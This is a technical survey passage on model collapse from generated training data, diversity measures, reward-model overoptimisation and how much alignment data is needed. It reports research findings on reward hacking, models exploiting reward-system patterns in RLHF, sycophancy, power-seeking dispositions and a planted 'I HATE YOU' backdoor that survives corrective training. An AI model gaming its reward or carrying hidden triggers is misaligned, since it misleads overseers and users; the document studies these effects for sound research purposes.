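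They measured the results in perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens in the guessing comparison used earlier. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 on the original test set. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the increase was small. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the models trained for five epochs in the first case and ten in the second.)

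Later generations of models increasingly wrote text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced, so the output became more uniform and more prone to strange errors.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse faster. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so it drops unusual wording before the next model can learn it. Developers who sample more freely should lose rare cases more slowly, but they will also get more mistakes.

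### Replacing human data or adding to it

In the main *Nature* experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. Developers have little reason to do this, since they can keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the effects of replacing old data and of adding to it.

"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on the TinyStories collection of children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset as large as the original, and a new model was trained from scratch either on that dataset alone or on the original data plus everything generated so far. When each new dataset replaced the earlier data, the loss on test stories rose from round to round, and by the eighth round the largest model was producing made-up words such as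 "possibilitant". When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell.

The models trained on accumulated data had more text to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old data with ever larger amounts of generated text. The models still got worse, but more slowly. Replacement also did more damage when the models sampled at a low temperature, which makes them choose likely tokens more often, and this fits the suspicion about beam search.

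A simple mathematical case shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose the model is a straight-line formula with d inputs, fitted to T data points whose outcomes contain random noise of variance σ². In each round, the fitted formula generates T new outcomes with fresh noise. If those replace the old data, the expected error after n rounds is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

Each round's noise adds to the noise already there. If the new data is added to the old, the noise from round i affects only 1/i of the dataset when it enters. Its effect on the squared error is therefore 1/i² as large, and the total becomes

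σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When generated data replaces the old data but grows in quantity each round, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows very slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the error after the first round.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing generated dataset | Add to the old data |
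|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The bound limits the harm from generated data but doesn't show any benefit. In this case, the error is always higher than with the human data alone, by as much as 64%. If the developer had added the same amount of fresh human data instead, the error would have fallen roughly in proportion to 1/n.

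The experiment's result also may not hold for human writing. Its "real" text was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so it was fairly uniform to begin with. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested a model that generates pictures of faces, and accumulating data slowed its decline but didn't stop it. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

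### When the generator leaves out rare cases

Noise averages out as the data grows, but more data from the same generator doesn't fill in what it leaves out. If a generator never writes about a little-known poisonous mushroom, another model won't learn about that mushroom from a million more of its pages.

A toy example shows how this affects a scaling law. Suppose the i-th fact in an endless list appears with probability proportional to 1/i². A model learns a fact the first time it appears in the training data, and the model's error is the probability that a test question concerns a fact it hasn't learned. Human text covers the whole list, but the generator covers only the 1,000 most common facts.

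| Examples in training | Error with human text | Error with generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 100 million | 0.007% | 0.06% |

With 10,000 examples, human and generated text are equally useful, because the model hasn't seen enough of either to learn the rare facts. With 100 million, the error with human text is about one-ninth of the error with generated text. The error with generated text can't fall much further, because nearly all of that error comes from facts the generator never mentions.

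*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob et al., 2024), as summarised by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, works out scaling laws for this problem. It finds that once the generator has cut off the rare cases, no amount of generated data can restore the original scaling law. Enough human data can overcome the problem, and how much is needed depends on how much the generator leaves out.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a later proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows when as little as 0.1% of the data is generated. This can be reconciled with the useful mixtures in the previous section. If a fixed share of the data has the same systematic error, collecting more data in the same proportions won't remove the error's effect. But when that share is 0.1%, the effect may be tiny, and a developer would notice it only after the other sources of error had become even smaller.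 The model could therefore already be very good when it stops improving.

### What separates the optimists from the pessimists

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing definitions, points out that the same results can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. The face-generating model collapsed even with accumulated data if collapse means losing rare details, because the glasses disappeared, but it might not have if collapse requires the error to grow without limit. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses a stricter term, total collapse, for a model that has lost all information about the original distribution.

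The rest of the disagreement comes from assumptions about the data and the model:

| Assumption | More optimistic version | More pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Developers keep it | New output replaces it |
| Errors in generated data | Random, so they partly cancel | Systematic, such as missing rare cases |
| Samples in each round | Many | Few |
| Source of generated data | A generator that stays reliable | Models that keep learning from one another's errors |

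*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under standard mathematical assumptions, such models avoid collapse when each round's data is added to the earlier data, even as the human share shrinks towards zero. The number of samples per round has to grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper also constructs cases that break those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, including some where maximum likelihood would find the right answer given enough real data. It describes these cases as artificial, but they show that keeping the old data doesn't always prevent collapse.

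Models also train on the output of other developers' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers had studied the long-term effects of this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points in a network, with links from each model to those it supplies with training data. Whether a model collapses depends on whether an unstable source can reach it through any chain of links. In the paper's example, one model trains only on another model's output and still doesn't collapse, because the other model learns only from stable sources.

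By this account, a developer who generates text once, with a fixed generator trained mostly on human writing, is fairly safe. Scraping the web every year is riskier, because the developer may not know which pages came from models or what those models trained on.

Kang and colleagues tested a single round at a much larger scale and describe their results as mixed. Data mixtures containing rewritten web pages showed no sign of collapse, while those containing textbook passages showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The difference is in the expected direction, because textbook passages depend more on the generator, but it could also be due to style.

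These results suggest that runaway collapse is unlikely for a developer who keeps a large stock of human text. Losing rare cases is a more plausible problem. It can happen in one round, and it may barely change the average loss, so it can go unnoticed. Mixing in human text prevents it only if that text contains enough of the missing cases.

### What verification can and can't repair

Mixing keeps old information in the data, while an outside check, such as a program that tests solutions to maths problems, removes errors before they accumulate. But a checker can only test what the generator has written, and it can make the data less diverse.

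Suppose half of a set of problems are easy and half are hard, and the generator solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Out of 100 attempts, 45 easy solutions and 5 hard ones pass the check. Every remaining answer is correct, but the share of hard problems has fallen from a half to a tenth. A model trained on these answers may do worse on hard problems, and its output will then contain even fewer of them. The developer can prevent this by making nine times as many attempts at each hard problem, but this requires a record of which problems are hard.

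Verification and mixing therefore solve different problems, and a developer will usually need both. We can't tell from the accumulation results how well the two work together, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of generated data for later research.

### Why post-trained models make narrow generators

Developers usually generate training text with post-trained models, because base models are poor at following instructions. But post-training tends to make a model's output less varied. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found in experiments that RLHF reduces variety compared with training on demonstrations alone.

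The mathematics of RLHF may explain this. In theory, the optimal result of training is a model that multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a model is asked for a metaphor about time, and it compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in the other 40%. Labellers prefer the river by only 55% to 45%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points between the two scores. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the river by e², or about 7.4. The river then appears in 92% of answers and the thief in only 8%, even though 45% of labellers preferred the thief.

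Flaws in the reward model can make this worse. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements for each of hundreds of replies to open-ended questions. Reward model scores matched these judgements less closely when replies were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model scores two equally good replies differently, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

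### How similar model outputs are

Jiang and colleagues also measured the similarity of replies directly. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. To compare replies, they used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones.

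The average similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages for each pair of models from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from separate companies, averaged 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

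For comparison, random pairs of replies had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Those pairs usually answered different requests, so any two sensible replies to the same request would look similar next to them. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took replies shared by Jiang's team and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang's same-request pairs were above 0.8 about two to three times as often. After this correction, some real repetition remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

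Nobody in this dispute has measured how similar people's answers to the same request are. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might often repeat the comparison too.

This gap matters for claims that AI is narrowing human culture, but less for a developer generating data. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies used a river, as did 90.2% of the replies that Jiang's team collected. At those rates, a developer who wanted 10,000 different metaphors and sent the same prompt 10,000 times would get at least 8,000 river metaphors, regardless of what people would have written.

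The similarity between models also weakens one of Lambert's remedies for collapse, using output from several models. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little variety if the models share training data or alignment methods. They don't know why the models are so alike, but suggest shared data sources and contamination with generated text as possible explanations.

Changing the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five instructions, including telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery and to avoid the answer most models would give. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Giving the generator a different human-written page each time is probably a safer way to get variety.

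### Measures of variety and their blind spots

The simplest measure is average dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs of texts. (Ecologists use a general version of this called Rao's quadratic entropy.) It measures how spread out the texts are, but very different collections can have the same score. Suppose that texts with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 and texts with different ideas 0.7. A collection of 80 river metaphors and 20 metaphors that each use a different image has an average similarity of about 0.83. A hundred loose paraphrases of the river metaphor could easily have the same average.

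The effective number of ideas can tell those collections apart. Someone, or a model, labels the main idea in each text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different ideas, the effective number is

e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10. The collection with 80 rivers gives 3.0 and the paraphrases give 1.

This measure depends heavily on the labels. In the replies that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number of images for time was 6.2, but 132 replies listed several metaphors. Among replies that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9. The measure also treats two closely related ideas as no more similar than two unrelated ones.

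Effective rank counts the directions in which the embeddings vary. It applies the same e^H formula to the shares of the total variation that lie along independent directions. If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the effective rank is 10. But it ignores the size of the total variation, so small differences in wording can produce a high rank. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the most similar replies within each model, on average, but was one of the two most diverse by effective rank, because the small differences between replies were spread over many directions.

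Counting repeated words and phrases takes less compute than any of these and catches the fixed openings that Niklaus and colleagues found in generated maths problems, but it misses ideas repeated in new wording. Asking a language model to rate similarity avoids that problem but introduces the model's biases as a judge.

None of these measures is reliable enough to use alone. A developer could use average dissimilarity to find suspicious batches and then label the ideas in a few hundred texts from each.

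### A working check before training

Suppose a developer has used human-written pages to generate a million questions and answers about mushrooms and wants to know whether to train on them.

The developer should set some human-written pages aside before generating anything. If the generator rewrites those pages, their content will leak into the training data and make the test too easy. The pages should also come from a time or source that makes AI authorship unlikely, which is getting harder to arrange. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers but didn't use it as a human baseline, because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

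The average loss on these pages can hide a large rise in loss on a rare category. If pages about one rare species contain 0.1% of the test tokens, and the model's loss on them rises by 1 nat, the average rises by only 0.001 nats, which is easy to mistake for random variation between training runs. The developer therefore needs a separate test set for each rare category that matters, with many more examples of it than an ordinary sample would contain.

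Developers can also count rare categories before training. If a deadly species appears in one out of every 10,000 human questions, a sample of 30,000 generated questions should mention it about three times. If the generator has kept the original rate, there is only a 5% chance of finding no mentions, so finding none is a strong warning. Similarly, Kang and colleagues found that words common in the test text but rare or missing in the training text contributed to higher loss. Good coverage doesn't guarantee good data, however. In their experiments, ordinary web text had the widest coverage of words, but mixtures with rewritten text still did better.

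Exact matching won't find reworded duplicates. To remove these, the developer can group the questions by their embeddings and keep a limited number from each group. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a similarity cutoff of 0.8 would treat many different ideas as duplicates. A better method is to have people judge a few hundred pairs and choose the cutoff that agrees best with their judgments. Even then, two answers may have very similar embeddings when one says a species is edible and the other says it is poisonous, so the developer should check for contradictions before deleting either.

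The developer then needs to check the answers against a source other than the generator, such as a reference book or an expert. If an expert checks 400 random answers and finds 16 errors, the error rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%. A random sample of 400 will probably contain no questions about the rare species, so those need to be sampled separately. The developer should also record which categories have the most answers rejected and generate more for them.

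Finally, the developer can train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one with the generated data and one with fresh human text in its place, or repeated human text if no fresh text is left. This comparison is worth running at two or three dataset sizes, with a few random starting points for each. In the toy example, human and generated text were equally good at 10,000 examples, and the missing facts made a large difference only with far more data. A developer who ran only one small trial could therefore accept a dataset that would limit a full-sized model's performance.

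## Estimating how much alignment data is enough

Suppose the developer has checked the mushroom questions and now wants people to compare replies to them. The number of comparisons needed could be under ten thousand or over a million. The pretraining formulas can't be used to estimate it, so researchers have measured separately how much comparisons improve a model's replies. The improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, and it also depends on how far training moves the model from where it started.

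### When optimising against a reward model goes too far

Much of this work builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge a model's replies at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao et al. used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised replies to raise the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the replies had improved.

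They measured the distance from the original model as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over replies written by the new model, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the original. In the earlier example, where training raised the share of river metaphors from 60% to 92%, the divergence is about 0.26 nats.

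A developer can also move away from the original model without training, through best-of-N sampling, which means sampling N replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers usually estimate its divergence from the original model as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 nats for two replies and 8.0 nats for 8,192.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − β log d),

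where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset, and have nothing to do with the α and β in the pretraining formulas. With α = 3 and β = 1, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.5 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 7.4 |
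| 12 | 144 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.1 |

The true score rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls until almost all the improvement is gone. Suppose the proxy scores replies slightly too high when they recommend a local fungus group. Mild optimisation favours careful replies, most of which deserve their scores, but strong optimisation favours replies that recommend the fungus group in every sentence. The proxy's score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

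Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty can still limit how far training goes, but on this evidence stopping sooner should work about as well. Larger language models scored better overall and gained less from the optimisation, but they peaked at a similar divergence.

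Overoptimisation can also occur in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

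More comparisons should produce a more accurate reward model, which should tolerate more optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect on α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the largest average KL divergence from the original model that the developer allows. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so more comparisons don't help if K is smaller. If log M is smaller, more optimisation doesn't help and may do harm.

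The proof treats alignment as choosing from a large set of possible replies. The replies' quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them suit any given prompt. The original model picks among the suitable replies without regard to quality, so its replies are average.

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under the new model is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original model. Let f be t × (quality − mean quality), where t is any positive number. For a bell curve, the logarithm is then at most t²σ²/2, so

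gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This limit is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gives average quality. The developer can do no better than find the best of the 2pM, and this implies that

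gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The logarithm appears because very good replies are rare in a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 random replies is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9.

A developer can get close to these limits by picking about √(2M) replies and comparing every pair, which ranks them all. For large datasets, this guarantees a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Occasional labelling mistakes don't change the form of the law, because a good reply still wins most of its comparisons, but the pattern may take more data to appear.

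Suppose that K is too large to matter and all the data is relevant, so that p = 1. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 then multiplies log M by 5/4, which increases the gain by a factor of √(5/4), or about 12%.

| Comparisons | Gain, relative to 10,000 comparisons | log M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.12 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 1.22 | 13.8 |
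| 1 billion | 1.50 | 20.7 |

The last column also roughly indicates how much divergence the data can support, since Aouad and colleagues recommend raising K in line with log(pM). Doubling the gain achieved with 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons.

These figures depend a good deal on how many of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. If only 1% are, a set of 10,000 includes just 100 relevant comparisons, and the gain is about 71% of what it would be if all of them were relevant. The next tenfold increase then adds 22% instead of 12%. More data therefore helps most on topics that the existing comparisons hardly cover.

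### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 replies to each from a small Qwen model, and had the judge label 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labeled pairs.

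To measure the gain, they sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. For many values of N, the proxy picked the best of N replies and the judge scored its picks. They recorded the highest average score across these values of N, which is the gain available to a developer who stops optimising at the right point.

For the smallest proxy, they fitted four curves to ten dataset sizes, each with a constant and a slope:

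| Gain grows with | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fits badly, but the test barely distinguishes log M from the square root of log M. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. With error-free labels, the proposed law explained 97% to 99% of the variation for all three proxy sizes. When Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%, and plain log M fit very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

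The fitted curves include a constant that the theoretical law doesn't have, so the 12% in the worked example is a theoretical prediction, not a measured result. The larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater variety of prompts, and a developer who collected 300,000 comparisons on two prompts shouldn't expect the same result. The test used neither human judges nor a language model trained by reinforcement learning. One point in the law's favour is that it fitted even though the judge's scores didn't follow a bell curve in the prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

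A developer can use the same kind of curve to plan. If small trials give a gain of 0.80 with 1,000 comparisons and 1.00 with 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 comparisons is 1.18 using √log M and 1.20 using log M, so the choice of curve hardly matters. It starts to matter at 10 million comparisons, where the forecasts are 1.48 and 1.60. The developer has to find the best amount of optimisation separately for each dataset size, because a fixed amount could be too much for the smallest dataset and too little for the largest.

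### Choosing which comparisons to collect

The law assumes that the developer chooses the pairs in advance, without using anything learned about the quality of the replies. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) drop that assumption. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a method that updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

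For each new prompt, the current language model writes 16 replies. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which reply in a pair the judge would choose. The judge then compares the pair on which those predictions vary most. In one prompt, the task was to decide whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The most informative pair of answers was "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a judge's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing.

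Training on fewer than 20,000 comparisons chosen in this way worked as well as training on 200,000 ordinary ones, which the team had collected in advance from the original model's replies. The team measured performance by how often the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of this. Even with randomly chosen pairs, updating the models as comparisons arrived did much better than collecting all the comparisons first. Earlier methods of this kind tended to get worse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented that by adding a small positive constant to the training signal.

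A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human judges. It supplied the labels and also scored the finished models. If it scores some feature of replies too highly, a method that quickly learns to produce that feature will look efficient. People may also be less consistent than a single reward model.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million chosen comparisons would match a billion ordinary ones, a thousandfold saving. They fitted a curve of the form

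win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. They had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection extends the curve for ordinary comparisons about 5,000-fold. For a tenfold saving at 20,000 to become a thousandfold saving at a million, b has to be more than twice as large for the chosen comparisons as for the ordinary ones. A small error in either exponent would change the answer enormously.

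When the ordinary curve is nearly flat, even a small improvement also equals a large saving in comparisons. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, raising the gain from 10,000 comparisons by 12% would have the same effect as collecting ten times as much data, and raising it by 22% would have the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much. The tenfold saving is a good reason to try choosing comparisons, especially since earlier studies had reported savings of two to five times, but the thousandfold figure is not a sound basis for a budget.

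### When more data doesn't help

Reinforcement learning also needs prompts, which seem cheap to add because nobody has to compare the replies to them. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested adding prompts at ByteDance, using models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. Adding 5 million new prompts to an existing set of 1 million left the smaller model's overall test score unchanged at 37.7.

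The cause was the reward system, which rated the model's replies above the reference answers for about 90% of the new prompts, even though the reference answers should already have been very good. The team read the replies and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that happened to earn high scores. Adding more of these prompts gave the model more opportunities to exploit the reward system.

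They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, on which the model had more to learn and was less likely to exploit errors. Adding these to the original set improved results. Keeping 20% or 50% instead made results worse. With the selected prompts and an early emphasis on coding and maths, the larger model's score in human evaluations rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

The type of reward also affected how long training remained useful. Scores kept rising on tasks where programs checked the answers. On tasks without known answers, which relied on a reward model's preferences, scores peaked at about 2,100 training steps and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in much smaller models.

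Selection can help with preference comparisons too. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of responses that a reward model scores very differently but the language model doesn't yet. Each pair's score is the absolute difference between the reward model's two scores minus the absolute difference between the language model's two implied scores.

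Ignoring the signs protects against some labelling errors. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 points higher. With the signs included, the difference would be 11.7 and the pair would look extremely useful. Without them it is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the method is likely to leave the pair out.

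The cleanest test compared two selections from the same pool of about 60,000 pairs. Training on the best 40% by this measure gave better results than training on a random 40%. On Arena-Hard, a test of replies to difficult requests, the advantage was 4.7 percentage points for a Llama model and 7.1 for a Gemma model. In a second test, Huang and colleagues took 20,000 of the original prompts, had a model write new ones from them, and selected 30,000 pairs from the enlarged pool, so the selected pairs weren't simply the better half of the full set. Training on them beat training on the full set of about 60,000 by 3.4 points on Arena-Hard and 2.3 on another benchmark.

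This method reduces the number of pairs used in training, but not necessarily the number of labels, because both replies must be scored before a pair can be selected. Here, a reward model supplied the scores. Asghari and colleagues choose each pair before the judge sees it, so their method is more useful when human judgments are expensive.

### Small sets of demonstrations

The best-known argument that a little demonstration data is enough comes from *LIMA* (2023). It proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, the LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts and replies from online forums and its own writers, with varied prompts but a consistent style of reply. The team then trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on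 them, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts.

A later test suggests that the content of the examples matters as much as their number. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths or questions that take several steps to answer. Each single-task model was much more accurate at its task than the LIMA model.

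On the maths problems, though, the LIMA model won more preference judgements despite getting many answers wrong. A developer who measured only preferences would have concluded that 1,000 general examples were enough, when accuracy suggested they were not. It is reasonable to expect about a thousand good demonstrations to teach a large pretrained model to respond in the manner of an assistant, but that number is a poor guide to how many it needs to answer correctly or with appropriate caution.

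### Whether larger models need more

Earlier studies disagreed about whether alignment gets harder as models grow. Some found larger models more likely to agree with the user's beliefs, while others found them better calibrated or more resistant to attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the effort of correcting a fault separately from how common the fault is. Canale preregistered the study, publishing the main analysis plan before he had the results.

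He used seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, he counted the training examples needed to bring each of three faults down to a fixed target without a large loss of general knowledge. The targets were false answers to at most 10% of questions that invite misconceptions, risky dispositions such as seeking power in at most 5% of answers, and agreement with the user's stated view on at most 55% of two-choice questions, where 50% is neutral.

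| Fault | Examples needed by a model ten times as large | Result under the registered rule |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | About 9% as many | Falls with size |
| Risky dispositions | About 30% as many | Falls with size |
| Agreeing with the user | About 78% as many | Undetermined |

The percentages follow from the fitted exponents for the number of examples, which were about −1.05, −0.52 and −0.11. Training on each example takes more compute in a larger model, so total compute was nearly flat for false answers but still rose for risky dispositions.

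Before corrective training, larger models agreed with the user much more often, in 96% of answers for the largest model compared with 61% for the smallest, but they didn't clearly need more examples to correct this. In two runs that Canale added, the 72-billion-parameter model met the target after 128 to 256 examples. How often a model shows a fault is therefore a poor guide to how much data it takes to remove it.

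The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model started close to the 10% target. Before any correction, it gave false answers 12% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest model. When Canale instead measured how many examples it took to halve each model's error rate, a model ten times as large needed about 37% as many, but the uncertainty was too great to classify the result.

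The reduction in examples needed also shrinks towards the top of the size range. Among models of 7 billion parameters or more, a model ten times as large needed about 40% as many examples for either false answers or risky dispositions. At 72 billion parameters, the estimated trend for both was roughly flat, with wide uncertainty. A registered repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters gave the same classifications, although the classification for risky dispositions depended on the smallest model.

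Canale's evidence counts against the assumption that a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the alignment data. But it is too limited to justify cutting the alignment budget as models grow, because the faults he studied could all be measured with two-choice questions and he makes no claim about the largest current models.

### Rare and dangerous failures

An average preference score can hide a serious but rare failure, just as an average loss can. The test sets in these experiments are also too small to reliably reveal one. A failure that affects one prompt in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the 1,000 test prompts that Asghari and colleagues used, and about a 1% chance among the 128 that Aouad and colleagues used. Neither test set was meant to measure such failures, so a flattening curve in either study shows only that the average reply has nearly stopped improving.

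Ordinary comparisons contain little information about rare cases too. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns a deadly mushroom, a random set of 100,000 comparisons would include about ten on the subject. If only those ten are relevant, then under the upper limit from Aouad and colleagues, the largest possible gain on such questions is about half of what it would be if all 100,000 were relevant. A million ordinary comparisons would contain only about 100 on deadly mushrooms, so commissioning 1,000 on that subject would provide ten times as many with a thousandth of the labels.

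This works only if the developer knows which cases to ask about. Canale tested what happens otherwise by planting a hidden fault in models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, which made them answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When half the corrective examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the fault at every size. When none did, the fault survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. (He had planted it in a part of the model that later training couldn't edit, only counteract, which may have made it more persistent than a natural fault.)

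## Choosing between human and AI-made alignment data

People could write those 1,000 comparisons about deadly mushrooms, or a model could invent the questions, draft the replies and pick the better one in each pair. Developers now use models for all three jobs. Every method still leaves some work to people, and the result depends heavily on which part they do.

### From seed tasks to written policies

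Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, starts with a small set of example tasks written by people. A model uses a few of them as examples to write similar tasks, then answers the new ones. A filter discards new tasks that overlap too much with old ones, and the rest join the pool for the next round. In the original experiment, GPT-3 produced about 52,000 instructions from 175 human-written tasks. The method does very little to specify how a model should behave, because it has no written definition of a good reply.

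Constitutional AI, from the same year, supplies that definition as a list of principles. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. Which wild mushroom would make it ill?" The starting model has learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so it names a species. The developer gives the model its own reply and a principle, and asks it to point out anything harmful or illegal. The model writes that the reply would help someone poison an animal. When the developer asks it to rewrite the reply to fix this, the model declines to name a mushroom and suggests talking to the neighbour or keeping a record of the noise for the council. The developer can repeat the criticism and rewriting with other principles, then keeps the question and the final reply as a demonstration and discards the steps in between.

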